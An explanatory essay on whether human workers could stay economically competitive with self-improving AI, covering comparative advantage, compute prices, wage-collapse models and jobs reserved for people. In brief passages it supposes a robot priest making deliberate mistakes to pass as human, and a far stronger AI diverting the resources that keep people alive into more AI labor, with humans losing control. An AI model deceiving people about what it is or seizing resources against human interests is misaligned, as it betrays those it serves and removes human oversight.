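# Whether humans could stay economically competitive with a self-improving AI

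## The question and the economics behind it

Most adults live by selling their work, or depend on someone who does. Advances in artificial intelligence (AI) raise the question of what a person's work would be worth if a machine could do all of it better, if a company could copy that machine in minutes, and if the machine kept improving while people stayed much as they are. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, the economist Robin Hanson traces this worry to at least 1821, when David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, wrote about machines that directly replace workers.

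Over the past two centuries, machines took over a great deal of work, yet average wages rose and mass unemployment never became permanent. Most economists concluded that automation creates at least as many opportunities as it destroys. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* accepts this record but argues that AI could break the pattern. Whether it could depends partly on what AI becomes able to do and partly on which outcome one has in mind.

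### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

"Humans will stay competitive" can mean four things: people will have work of some kind; they will earn at least a subsistence wage, the lowest wage on which a human can stay alive; they will hold a significant share of the world's income, whether from work or property; or they will keep control over what happens to them and their societies.

Suppose a man in some future city checks parcels for an AI-run warehouse at 40 cents an hour. He earns four dollars for a ten-hour day, but food and a bed cost him fifteen, so he cannot live on what his job pays. Because he owns no land or shares, almost none of the city's enormous income reaches him. Whoever decides how much land goes to farms and how much to data centers does not need his labor and has no reason to ask his opinion.

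Some job is nearly always available because, as Epoch AI points out, anyone can "create" one by accepting a low enough wage, or none. So a proof that humans will still have work settles very little. *Why I'm worried about job loss* makes the same complaint about economists who offer such proofs as comfort, because the work may be scarce and badly paid, and the gains may go to whoever owns the machines.

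Conversely, people can live well without earning wages, as a retired couple with a good pension does. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect something similar for most of humanity. They write for Mechanize, a start-up that works on automating labor, and they think wages could fall below subsistence while living standards rise sharply, because people also draw income from investments and other sources. That could happen, but only if ordinary people own something or governments pay them, and nobody later takes the property or the payments away. Their comfort would then depend much more on the fourth outcome, control, than on the first.

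Economists track one part of the third outcome with the labor share, the fraction of total income that goes to human work. In the United States it was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). The labor share doesn't isolate AI's effect, because it has been falling for decades, partly due to weaker trade unions and globalization, according to GDN Online. Pay can also rise while the share falls. If wages double while the economy grows tenfold, a labor share of 50 percent drops to 10 percent.

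### How a market sets a wage

In a competitive market, pay for an hour of work tends toward the value of what one more hour adds, which economists call the marginal product of labor. Suppose a bakery has two ovens and four bakers. If a fifth baker would add 30 dollars' worth of bread an hour, the owner will pay up to 30 dollars an hour for one, and rival bakeries will bid the wage up toward that figure. A sixth baker has to wait for an oven and adds only 20 dollars' worth. Once the town has enough bakers for every bakery to have a sixth, they all earn about 20 dollars an hour, because a bakery would lose only that much output if any one of them left.

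The extra bakers are substitutes for the ones already there because each can do another's job. A third oven is a complement because it makes every baker more productive, and wages go up.

Epoch AI puts the same logic into a standard formula for a whole economy:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ

Here Y is total output, L is the amount of labor, K is the amount of capital (factories, roads, tools) and A is the level of technology. The exponents a and b lie between 0 and 1 and express how strongly output responds to each input. The wage is the extra output from one more unit of labor, which works out as:

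wage = a × A × Kᵇ ÷ L¹⁻ᵃ

The wage rises with more capital or better technology and falls with more labor. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.4, which are made-up but ordinary values, a tenfold increase in labor alone cuts the wage to about 40 percent of its old level. The wage returns to its old level if capital also grows tenfold, or if technology improves by a factor of about 2.5 instead.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do all the paid work that humans can do. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) models its arrival by replacing labor, L, in the formula with L + M, where M stands for machines. A machine that can replace a person in every job affects wages just as one more worker would. As machines are added, labor becomes more plentiful, and wages fall for both humans and machines unless something else rises to match.

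Technology (A) and capital (K) would probably grow along with labor (L), because AGI could do research and help build factories. The formula alone therefore can't determine the outcome. Epoch AI suspects that labor might still grow faster for a while, since the world's supply of computing hardware routinely doubles every few years and nobody could double the American railroad network that quickly. Much depends on these relative growth rates and on whether some input, such as land, cannot grow at all.

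The same technology can complement human workers at first and replace them later. A program that reads chest X-rays better than a radiologist replaces the radiologist at that task, but, as Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* observes, someone still has to talk to the patient and judge whether an abnormality needs treatment. Faster reading can make that person more valuable. In Hanson's economic model, every job complements every other, so when computers do a few jobs cheaply, the people in the remaining jobs earn more. Computers then get cheaper and take over more jobs. Once they do most jobs, human wages can fall as fast as the price of computers, unless owners of capital place a special value on services that only humans can provide.

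Simulations that Korinek describes from his work with the economist Donghyun Suh show the same pattern. In one, AI takes 20 years to automate everything, and wages grow at first but collapse before automation is complete. In another, it takes five years, and the collapse starts in the third year. If there are always some tasks that machines can't do, or that people choose to keep for themselves, wages can keep rising. The speeds are assumed, so the dates mean little. The pattern matters more, because optimists and pessimists would both predict rising pay in the early years of AI, which makes today's wages a poor guide to what happens later.

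Automation has lowered wages before. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that the power loom displaced several hundred thousand skilled weavers in Britain within a few decades, and that the real wages of those who kept working at handlooms more than halved between 1806 and 1820. Acemoglu and Johnson also doubt that marginal product alone determines wages. They argue that automation raises wages only if it comes with new tasks for people or enough hiring in related industries, and only if workers have the bargaining power to claim part of the gain. If they are right, the competitive formula overestimates the wages of workers without that power.

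### Opportunity cost and the two kinds of advantage

Much of the argument about AI and wages depends on a distinction that Ricardo made famous. A producer has an absolute advantage in a task if it can do the task with fewer resources than another producer. It has a comparative advantage if it can do the task at a lower opportunity cost, which is the value of the best other use of the same time, land or equipment. One producer can have the absolute advantage in a task while another has the comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary should still leave the typing to him, because she could spend that time on surgery.

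AI has an opportunity cost too, because it runs on compute, the computing power that the available chips and electricity can supply at any moment. Compute is currently scarce, and demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. As long as compute is scarce, an hour of it used for one job is unavailable for another. This leaves room for people to work even if AI could do every job better, but it doesn't determine how much work they would have or at what wage.

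### What sets AI apart from earlier machines

Raising a human worker takes about 20 years of food, care and schooling. A second worker takes another 20 years, and nobody can copy the first worker's experience into the second. With AI, developers do nearly all of this work once, when they train the model. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* explains that developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips, while each running copy needs only a few dozen. If training took 30,000 chips and a copy needs 30, the same chips can run a thousand copies as soon as training ends, each with everything the model learned.

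Because a trained AI can be copied, a company can spread the cost of training over every copy, which could justify spending a billion dollars on skills that would never be worth that much in a single doctor who sees a few dozen patients a day. The company can also use extra compute both to run more copies and to train a better model, which makes each copy more productive. Human economies get part of this benefit, because a larger population makes more discoveries, but they cannot duplicate their best workers. Cold Takes' *The Duplicator* imagines a machine that copies people and argues that productivity would explode.

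Copying matters for wages because it removes the limit on the supply of labor, which has protected human workers. According to Korinek, land was scarce before the Industrial Revolution, and people multiplied until their work earned them bare survival. Afterwards, machines and technology grew much faster than the population, so workers became the scarce input. Output in the advanced countries grew about twentyfold, and wages followed. Human labor was special in that history only because it was hard to get more of it.

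Earlier machines did particular kinds of work. A power loom could weave cloth but couldn't keep accounts, so people who lost one kind of work, or at least their children, could move to another, and new kinds kept appearing. Much of the current debate about AI and jobs is about whether this will happen again. Tawil, in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, reduces that debate to two questions: when AI will complete many work tasks reliably, and how strong job creation will be. AGI would weaken the link between job creation and human wages, because even if new jobs were plentiful, an AI able to do all existing work might be able to do them too, perhaps from the day they appeared.

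In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) defines AGI as the knowledge of how to turn compute into every kind of useful work. He stresses that this makes replacing people feasible, but not necessarily worthwhile. If copying what a good therapist does took an enormous amount of compute, it might be better to leave therapy to therapists and use the chips elsewhere. The effect of AGI on the labor market would therefore depend heavily on how much it costs to run.

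The third difference is self-improvement. A self-improving AI does the research that makes it or its successors more capable, whereas better looms had to be designed by engineers, who were limited in number. A person who spent four years retraining would then have to compete with the AI as it was at the end of that time. How quickly it would improve depends, among other things, on whether the number of AIs doing research grows faster than new ideas get harder to find.

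Self-improvement could lead to superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at almost everything. Some writers combine the two ideas. Restrepo, for example, describes superintelligence as AGI that improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. But the two are distinct, since an AI might improve itself for a while and then level off, or human researchers might build a superintelligence without much help from earlier AI. Several of the gloomier predictions about wages assume only an AI that can do what people do, cheaply and in large numbers, and don't depend on self-improvement or superintelligence.

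### Six answers

Writers on the subject have arrived at six main views of what would follow.

- Comparative advantage could keep human work plentiful and well paid, which the economics blogger Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, calls possible and not certain, so long as AI does not compete with people for the things they need to live.
- Some work will go on needing people because customers want a human to do it, as with therapists, athletes and priests, though Korinek, who lists many such cases, expects most of them to shrink with time.
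- Wages will survive and may even exceed today's on average, while the labor share falls toward zero and nearly all income goes to the owners of compute, as Restrepo concludes from his model.
- AI will bid up the price of land and energy until ordinary people cannot afford to live on what they earn, a possibility that Korinek raises in Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*.
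- A far stronger AI would have no reason to trade with people at all, since, as a commenter argues under *AGI will not make labor worthless*, it could put the resources that keep them alive into producing more AI labor.
- People will lose control without any theft or violence, through a long series of lawful decisions, as governments and companies come to depend less and less on human work and human consent.

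## The case that comparative advantage keeps human work valuable

Noah Smith made this case on his blog, Noahpinion, in March 2024. He accepts the main premise of the technologists he argues with, that AI may someday do every task better than any human. He thinks most people could still have well-paid jobs even then, many of them much like the jobs people had in 2024.

Many readers took this as a promise. When Smith reposted the piece in 2026, he explained that he had only called the happy outcome possible, although the original did add "perhaps even likely". He also stressed that it depends on AI-specific constraints, which limit the supply of AI without limiting what humans need to live. He names two, the amount of compute in the world and restrictions on the land and energy that data centers may use. Smith therefore wants laws that stop AI from using too much of what people need to live,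 though perhaps not the hard cap on data centers that Senator Bernie Sanders advocates.

### Why the worse doctor sees the patient

In Smith's example, either an AI or a human doctor could spend an hour with a patient. The AI would use one unit of compute and produce $1,000 of value, while the doctor would produce only $200. But the AI could produce $2,000 by using that compute for electrical engineering, so assigning it to the appointment would give up $2,000 to gain $1,000.

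If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, together they produce $2,200 an hour. If the AI sees the patient instead, it produces $1,000 and the human does other work, which earns her less than medicine would, so the total is below $1,200.

Prices lead to the same result without anyone planning it. Engineering firms will pay up to $2,000 for the unit of compute, and no patient will outbid them for an appointment worth $1,000. So the human doctor faces no competition from AI and can charge up to $200, or somewhat less if other human doctors want the same patient.

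The example so far explains why she has a job, but Smith's case for high pay relies on growth. If AI makes the economy grow by 10 or 20 percent a year, output per person could eventually reach $10 million, and people that rich would readily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. That output would be nearly 120 times the American figure for 2024, which was about $85,000 per person. A doctor whose fee had risen from $200 to $2,000 would be much better off than now but would receive a far smaller share of total income. Smith acknowledges this, and expects doctors and hairdressers to resent a modest raise if a few owners of AI become "quadrillionaires".

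In *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, Hendrickson (2026) uses two farmers to show that one producer can improve greatly without changing who should do what. Betty can grow ten carrots or five bananas. Adam can grow eight carrots or two bananas. Betty gives up two carrots for each banana she grows and Adam gives up four, so Betty should grow the bananas. Adam then discovers a technology that lets him grow ten times as much of either crop. He can now grow more of either crop than Betty, but he still gives up four carrots for each banana, so Betty should still grow the bananas.

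The same numbers limit what Betty can earn. Adam will never give more than four carrots for a banana, because he can grow one himself by giving up four, so her five bananas bring her at most 20 carrots. That limit stays the same if he becomes a thousand times better instead of ten. She also can't end up with fewer than ten carrots, since she can always grow her own. As Adam improves, Betty still has work and enough to eat, but her share of the harvest shrinks toward nothing. Her ten-carrot minimum depends on having a field, so a laborer without land has no such guarantee.

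To apply the idea to a whole economy, Hendrickson compares what it costs to get a task done in each of the two ways. Let w be the wage and c the price of a unit of compute. For any task j, let L(j) be the amount of it that a worker completes and A(j) the amount that a unit of compute completes. Employers will choose the worker whenever

w ÷ L(j) < c ÷ A(j)

which is the same as

w < c × L(j) ÷ A(j)

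In the second line, the highest wage at which a person can keep the task is the price of compute multiplied by the person's productivity relative to AI. As AI gets better at everything, Hendrickson expects firms to want more compute and fewer workers, so wages fall relative to the price of compute until people are worth hiring for something. He argues that running more AI agents doesn't change this, because the agents also need compute and drive up its price. Cheap labor also gives people a reason to invent new tasks that use it.

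The essay *What will remain for people to do* makes the same general point about AGI, and economists on both sides of the debate can accept it. But in Hendrickson's account, humans keep working because their wages fall, and he grants that comparative advantage would be little comfort if everyone were living at subsistence. He looks for the answer in how firms invest, since they can fund automation or new work for people, whichever pays better.

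### What cheap compute does to the doctor's pay

Smith doesn't specify how many $2,000 engineering jobs there are. Suppose compute becomes so plentiful that AI does all of them, then all the jobs worth $1,500, and so on, until the best remaining use for another unit of compute is worth only $100. Every unit then rents for about $100, because its owner has no better offer. AI can serve both markets, and an AI appointment costs about $100.

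The human doctor still achieves a fifth of what the AI does in an hour. It would take five of her hours to replace one AI appointment, so she can charge at most a fifth of its price, or $20 an hour. She still has work, but at a tenth of the pay, because the price of compute has fallen while her medical skill and the AI's have stayed the same.

She could look for a job in which her productivity is closer to the AI's. If she were half as productive as the AI at teaching, for example, she could earn up to $50. But her pay would still rise and fall with the price of compute, and Hendrickson's rule doesn't guarantee that she would earn enough to live on. Restrepo has proved that the complete split in Smith's example, with AI in some jobs and humans in the others, ends once compute is abundant enough.

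Twenty dollars might also buy more than it does now. If AI makes clothes, medicine and entertainment nearly free, even a low wage could buy a lot of them, but it might not buy more of the things that depend on land and energy, which AI also needs.

People have often told Smith that he underestimates how cheap compute will get, and he answers that no amount of abundance would change his argument. He argues that more AI makes society richer and so increases demand for AI, which raises the opportunity cost of using it for anything but its most productive tasks "without limit".

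Smith is right that a low production cost doesn't by itself mean a low price. If a unit of compute costs $1 to produce and somebody has a $2,000 use for it, it rents for $2,000. But at that profit, producers and their competitors will want to make many more units, until the most valuable uses run out and the price approaches the cost. The price stays high only if something prevents them from expanding, so Smith's reply still depends on an AI-specific constraint.

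The reply also goes from the total value of AI's work to the value of one more unit, but the two can move in opposite directions. If spending on compute grows a hundredfold while the amount of compute grows a thousandfold, the price per unit falls by 90%, even though the world is far richer. One of Smith's readers illustrated this with stock trading. If an AI can earn $1,000 an hour trading stocks, its owners will run more copies. A billion copies can't all earn that much, because the stock market doesn't offer a trillion dollars an hour in profits. Owners will put later copies to work in medicine, and after that on tasks worth a few cents.

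Steven Byrnes, in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025), traces the disagreement to two principles that economists have good historical reasons to believe. When the number of workers grows, people find new productive work for them, so labor keeps its value. When demand for a manufactured product grows, its makers learn to produce it more cheaply, so its price eventually falls. AI is both a worker and a manufactured product, and Smith applies the first principle to it while his critics apply the second.

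The record so far favors the critics. Econlib cites a Stanford report which found that the cost of running an AI at the level of GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024, while demand for AI was booming. Much of that drop came from getting the same results with less computation, so an hour on a chip did not become 280 times cheaper. But the highest wage a human can earn when competing with AI at a fixed task depends on what it costs AI to do the task, and that wage falls just as far if AI needs less compute as it does if compute gets cheaper.

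Econlib expects the decline to slow because transistors are approaching the size of atoms. Current transistor gates sit about 48 nanometers apart, and the smallest physically possible gate is about 0.34 nanometers wide, which Econlib calculates leaves room for a 140-fold improvement. This understates the physical limit because it compares only lengths. Shrinking transistors by the same factor in both length and width would fit about 20,000 times as many into the same area. Manufacturers can also make more chips.

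Smith's evidence is Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. Energy prices have changed little, so he infers that something other than energy must be limiting the supply of compute. Compute probably has bottlenecks of its own. But a factory that costs twice as much can still make compute cheaper if its chips do more than twice the work, so rising factory costs alone don't keep compute scarce.

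Smith accepts one version of a wage collapse. In an update to his post, he describes Korinek and Suh's model, in which highly paid specialists suddenly lose the premium on their skills when machines take over the last task that only people could do. He calls this a partial collapse and insists that people would not become obsolete. His argument still defends the existence of human work, but it concedes much of his title's claim that the work would be "high-paying".

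### Quality, handovers and speed

Within days of Smith's original post, the technology blogger Steve Newman replied in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* (2024). He objects that the simple model leaves out practical features of jobs.

One is quality. Newman would not want a human surgeon if an AI surgeon had a higher success rate, and he doubts that companies would have people drive delivery vans once AI drove more safely. The calculation that gave the doctor $20 assumed that five of her hours could replace one of the AI's. This is reasonable for typing letters but not for surgery, because a patient who needs one good operation can't have five mediocre ones instead.

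Suppose instead that the patient needs exactly one appointment, worth $1,000 with the AI and $200 with the human. If the AI costs $100, the patient comes out $900 ahead. To match that, the human would have to treat the patient for free and pay them $700. She can charge anything only if an AI appointment costs more than $800.

Poor work can also waste expensive materials. If a human cutter ruins one silk panel in 20, and each panel is worth $400, the mistakes cost the workshop an average of $20 per panel. If an AI ruins none and costs $30 a panel, the cutter would have to work for less than $10 a panel to be the cheaper choice.

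A reader defended Smith by arguing that AI would be too valuable to use for such jobs, since its owners would need it for fusion research or curing diseases. That argument works if compute rents for $2,000 a unit but not if it rents for $100, so the strength of Newman's objection also depends on how scarce compute remains.

Handing work to a person is a separate cost. The customer has to find a worker, agree on a price and explain the job, and Newman expects that AI could often finish it before the explanation was over. If hiring a person takes $25 worth of the customer's time and trouble, a job worth $20 to the customer won't exist even if the person offers to do it for nothing. This weakens the claim that everyone can always find some work, which otherwise looks like the safest part of the argument.

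*Why I'm worried about job loss* argues that many routine office jobs survive today because organizations are slow to change, not because of comparative advantage. The post predicts that this protection will erode.

Newman also worries that the jobs in which people have a comparative advantage might change faster than people can learn them. Smith raises the same problem. He imagines AI taking over medicine, then the job returning to humans a decade later, when compute has more valuable uses. By then the medical schools would have withered. Newman complains that Smith mentions this danger but doesn't let it affect his conclusion.

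Smith and Newman then corresponded by email. In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, Newman presses a question he considers more basic than these objections. He asks why a ruler of the whole planet who cared only about producing as much as possible would feed and house human workers, when the same land, materials and electricity could go into chip factories, solar panels and robots that would soon recoup the investment. A farm might be worth more as a site for solar panels, whatever the farmer's comparative advantage.

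Smith compares this to a textbook case in which one person is born owning everything and everyone else starves. Economists call even that outcome efficient, in the narrow sense that nobody else could gain without the owner losing something. He says comparative advantage requires a limit on how much compute the ruler can build, so that getting rid of the humans and using their energy for AI would not work. Newman asks whether the ruler wouldn't invest in removing that limit over the long term. Smith says he doesn't know, because it depends on the technology. Newman suggests that, despite Rock's Law, the world could keep building chip factories as each one became more expensive, and could use the previous generation if the newest kind cost too much. Smith agrees.

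By the end of the exchange they agree on most of the economics:

- If some natural limit prevents society from efficiently turning ever more resources into AI, people should have plenty of work.
- A government could get the same result with an artificial limit, such as a cap on the energy that goes to data centers.
- A government could also share out the wealth, for example by nationalizing natural resources and paying the proceeds to everyone, as the Alaska Permanent Fund does with oil money. People might then lack jobs but would not need them.
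- If none of this happens, a large part of the population could become destitute. Smith adds that this would also require AI to replace every human skill.

Newman doesn't expect a serious natural limit to appear. If he is right, human wages depend on what governments do, and Newman had already objected in his original post that this is an argument about politics, not comparative advantage. Smith comes close to accepting the point in his 2026 repost, which he presents as a case for limiting data centers by law.

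### Why horses lost their jobs and people might not

Horses also had a comparative advantage, but it didn't prevent their decline. Their number in the United States rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920, according to *You are not a horse* (2026), by the economist Brian Albrecht. Horses therefore did well for decades after steam engines arrived, but by 1960 only about 3 million farm horses and mules remained.

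Smith attributes the decline of horses to competition for city land and human time. Stables took up land and horses needed care, and once motor vehicles appeared, people had more profitable uses for both. Food was not the problem, because calories became cheaper. A horse could still pull a cart, but its work no longer paid for its stall. Smith thinks that human work could likewise stop paying for the energy people need, if AI's owners bid up the price of energy far enough.

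The economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok is more optimistic. In *AGI will not make labor worthless*, he points out that over the past three centuries, population growth, trade and better communications have exposed low-skilled workers to competition from more and more people who are better than they are at everything. Their incomes rose anyway, because they could specialize and trade with the more skilled. A reader replied that about a fifth of people in Africa are undernourished and that a billion people there can't afford a healthy diet, even though they all have a comparative advantage in something.

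Other readers raised the example of horses, and Tabarrok answered that engines were nearly perfect substitutes for horses, whereas AI would be an imperfect substitute for people. He calls a substitute perfect if it replaces the original at the same rate in every task. To be a perfect substitute for people, an AI that did the work of ten programmers would also have to do the work of exactly ten mechanics and ten piano teachers. Engines were roughly a hundred times better than horses at everything horses did. AI is likely to be more uneven, perhaps matching 1,000 programmers but only two economists.

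Tabarrok also cites research on workers with and without college degrees. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily employers can replace one group with another, and it is infinite for perfect substitutes. For these two groups it is just under 2, so if graduates become 10 percent more expensive relative to other workers, employers reduce the ratio of graduates to other workers by a little under 20 percent. Since even two groups of humans are imperfect substitutes for each other, he thinks AI is unlikely to be a perfect substitute for humans.

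Tabarrok's critics answered that one imperfect substitute can still drive out another. An engine with a hundred times the power of a horse and ten times its turning force is an imperfect substitute by his definition, yet nobody who needed power or turning force would buy the horse. Horses still had some advantages over engines, such as finding their own food and repairing themselves. And where engines were even slightly better, factories could make them much faster than breeders could raise horses.

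Hendrickson's rule helps show how much people gain from AI being better at some jobs than others. If a unit of compute matches 1,000 programmers or two economists, a programmer can earn at most a thousandth of its price and an economist at most half. People would do far better as economists, but if the unit rents for a dollar an hour, each economist can earn at most 50 cents an hour. Tabarrok himself grants that people could produce more and still earn less if AI made the things they produce cheap enough.

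He puts more weight on tools. Farmers still make a living although food prices have plummeted, because they, unlike horses, can use tractors to grow much more. He expects AI to bring many inventions that raise human productivity in the same way. Like Korinek, he notes that technology and capital have grown faster than the labor force so far, which let wages rise even though workers are perfect substitutes for one another.

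That history is a good reason not to assume that more competition means lower pay. But it would repeat only if technology and capital also grew faster than a workforce that companies can copy. And a robot can drive a tractor, so the farmer gains from better tractors only as long as capable robots are scarce or expensive. Tabarrok would worry if AI's intelligence stalled while robots improved, because robots of roughly human ability would replace many workers without adding much to growth. He thinks this is unlikely, but one reader replied that robotics was already advancing about as fast as the rest of AI.

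Finally, Tabarrok points out that people own AI, while horses owned nothing. When farms and transport became mechanized, people spent most of the extra income on things that horses couldn't provide. The owners of AI will also have a great deal of money, which they can spend on goods and services from other people. This protects the owners more reliably than the workers, since a nurse who owns no shares benefits only if shareholders want human nurses. One of Tabarrok's readers also objected that humans may not keep ownership of AI, and Smith shares this worry.

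In *You are not a horse*, Albrecht argues from accounting that demand for human labor would reach zero only if none of anyone's spending paid for human work at any stage, from the farm to the shop. He supposes that AI does all the work in 85 percent of the economy, and that the remaining 15 percent of spending goes to services such as elder care, therapy and live performance, where human labor makes up at least 30 percent of the cost. Workers would then receive at least 4.5 percent of all spending (0.15 × 0.30).

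American workers now receive just over half of all income, so the economy would have to grow about twelvefold before 4.5 percent of it paid them as much in total as they earn today. Smith's scenario of $10 million per person would be more than enough, but a slower boom might not be. Albrecht concedes that the argument would fail if there were a perfect substitute for human labor. He also assumes the 15 percent figure, which requires customers to keep paying for people even when AI offers the same service for less.

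## The case that some work will keep needing people

In Smith's argument, wages are protected only while compute is scarce. Other writers think people have a better defense because AI will never fully replace them, or will take a very long time to do so. They give four reasons: new and harder tasks keep appearing, some customers want a person, someone has to check AI's work and answer for it, and organizations change slowly. Which reason is right matters because improvements in AI may remove limits on what it can do without changing, for example, a parishioner's wish for a human priest.

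### New and harder tasks

Software is the usual example. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a large machine-learning conference, notes that programmers' tools have improved in several waves since machine code, each of which made programmers nearly ten times as productive. Employment in software engineering still grew by a factor of roughly 10,000, because there was so much more code to write.

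Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, doubt that new jobs are as new as they look. They divide work into tasks so small that they never change. Prompt engineering, or writing instructions for an AI, consists of deciding what you want, writing it down, reading the answer and judging whether to try again, all of which people did long before AI. So new jobs help people only if some of these tasks are too hard for machines.

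Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity, measured by how much compute a machine needs to do them. Adding a column of numbers takes very little compute. Walking over rough ground takes a lot, though people find it easy. In their model, machines can do every task below some level of complexity at any moment, and only people can do the tasks above it. That level rises exponentially, as computing power has. The tasks are complements, so doing much more of one is of little use without more of the others.

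Suppose first that the number of machines is fixed. Let F be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital and L the amount of labor, in units such that one unit of either does the same amount of an automated task. People are scarcer than machines, and earn more, as long as

K ÷ L > F ÷ (1 − F)

With ten units of capital per worker, wages stay above the cost of using a machine until machines can do ten elevenths of all tasks, or about 91 percent. Beyond that point there are too many workers for the human-only tasks, so some must take jobs that machines can also do, for what a machine would cost, and competition pulls everyone else's wage down to the same level. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks. They start to plunge at about 83 percent and lose about 85 percent of their value, reaching their lowest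 point while machines still can't do a tenth of all tasks.

In reality people also build more machines. This makes labor scarce again, so wages depend on whether capital accumulates faster than tasks are automated. That depends in turn on how many extremely hard tasks there are.

If the complexity of human tasks has an upper limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse, however much people save. Korinek and Suh take this possibility seriously because the human brain is finite, which suggests that no human task requires unlimited computation.

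If complexity has no upper limit, some tasks always remain for people, but that alone doesn't save wages. In the version of the model with an endless tail of ever harder tasks, the share that only people can do shrinks by a constant percentage each year. Call that rate q. It is low if the tail is thick, meaning that a large share of tasks is very hard, and high if AI improves fast. Let s be the rate at which capital grows once machines do nearly everything, and let σ measure how easily one task can stand in for another. In the long run:

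wage growth = q ÷ (1 − σ), if q is at most (1 − σ) × s

wage growth = (s − q) ÷ σ, if q is between (1 − σ) × s and s

If q exceeds s, automation outruns saving and wages collapse to the machine's level, where they stay.

The values that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations make s 18 percent a year and σ 0.5. If the human-only share shrinks by 1 percent a year, wages grow by about 2 percent, roughly what rich countries have been used to. Faster automation is better for workers up to a point, and wages grow fastest, at 18 percent a year, when q is 9 percent. At 12 percent, wage growth is down to 12 percent. Above 18 percent, wages collapse. Between 9 and 18 percent, wages rise forever but more slowly than output, so the labor share falls toward zero. (The paper has the share rising to one in this range, which looks like a slip, since it contradicts the paper's own growth rates.)

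A wage collapse can also be temporary. In one simulation, AI automates a large block of tasks within a few years but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages crash, then begin to recover in about the ninth year, when enough new capital has accumulated to make workers scarce again.

Two extensions of Korinek and Suh's model make it harder for wages to keep rising. If workers differ in the hardest task they can do, a shrinking group of the most capable earns more and more, while everyone else's wages fall to the cost of having a machine do the same work. If production needs an input in fixed supply, such as certain minerals, capital eventually stops growing and wages fall to that same level, even if there is no limit to how hard tasks can get. When Korinek and Suh assume that the fixed input receives a tenth of output and automation continues at its ordinary pace, wages peak after about ten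 years.

Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, focuses on the number of tasks rather than their difficulty. Someone has to turn a messy need into a job an AI can attempt, by specifying it, supplying the data, checking the result and making it safe to pay for. Suppose this costs $30 and the AI then creates $90 of value. Entrepreneurs will keep setting up such jobs until they have used all the available compute, which then rents for $60 per job. People who save compute, or solve what the AI can't, earn something because compute has a price. If the setup cost were $90 or more, nobody would create new jobs, and AI would fill the existing ones.

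Garicano assumes that every extra job is worth as much as the last and costs as much to set up. Smith's critics rejected the same assumption for stock trading. Garicano's result also shows only that wages stay above zero, and they may still be too low to live on.

### Customers who want a person

Many people would rather confess to a priest than to a machine, and a defendant may feel entitled to a human judge. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs". In their model, these jobs have the same effect on wages as an endless supply of tasks that machines can't yet do. If society permanently reserves a tenth of all tasks for people, labor becomes scarce once there are more than nine units of capital per worker, and after that more capital raises wages.

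This result depends on the model's assumption that the reserved tasks are complements to everything else, so the economy can't grow much without more of them. The assumption seems right for judges if more business brings more lawsuits. It is less convincing for priests, because a country can double its steel output without holding more religious services. Restrepo treats most work of this kind as supplementary, meaning that the amount of it can stay fixed while the rest of the economy grows.

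Korinek and Suh also give two reasons why these jobs may not last. If AI judges became clearly fairer and less erratic than human ones, it would be hard to justify letting human judges decide anyone's liberty. Robots might also become so lifelike that customers couldn't tell them from humans. A robot priest could even make a few deliberate mistakes to pass as human. A market for human work would then need a way to prove that a human did it. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect such proof to become valuable, along with work that people prize for status or human connection.

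People can prefer human workers for different reasons. A patient who wants a human nurse because robots are clumsy will change her mind when they stop being clumsy. A sports fan doesn't care that a motorcycle is faster than any sprinter, so his preference could survive any improvement in machines. But a few sprinters can entertain a billion people, so his preference supports very few jobs. A lasting preference for humans creates many jobs only where each customer needs someone's time, as in elder care or teaching.

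Governments can also reserve work for people by law. Korinek and Suh work out the policy that would make wages grow fastest if AI could otherwise automate everything in 20 years. The government would leave automation alone for the first 14 years and then slow it, and wages would rise exponentially instead of collapsing. The policy reduces output only slightly at first, but eventually the country gives up almost all the output it could have had. That would be hard to defend in every election, or to sustain against a neighbor that had let automation continue.

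### Someone to check the work and answer for it

Catalini and colleagues argue that the cost of having AI do a task falls as compute gets cheaper and data accumulate, while the cost of checking the result falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. Suppose an AI drafts 500 contracts overnight and a lawyer needs an hour to check each one. The firm can vouch for only about eight of them by the next evening. Catalini and colleagues think this explains why AI first became popular for chat, pictures and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds.

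They conclude that checking AI's work, not intelligence, will limit growth, and that people who can do this checking will be well paid. They see three main roles for humans: checking AI's work and taking responsibility for it, deciding between conflicting aims, and working on problems that have no useful data yet.

But they call each of these roles "precarious" and the current arrangement, in which humans supervise AI, "dynamically unstable". One reason is that experts learn by doing junior work. If AI takes that work, the next generation won't learn enough to check what AI does. Catalini and colleagues cite evidence that employment among young workers in exposed occupations is already falling. Another reason is that experts who correct an AI's mistakes produce the data needed to train their replacement. Catalini and colleagues also expect the area where AI lacks useful data to shrink as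 AI gets better at simulating the world.

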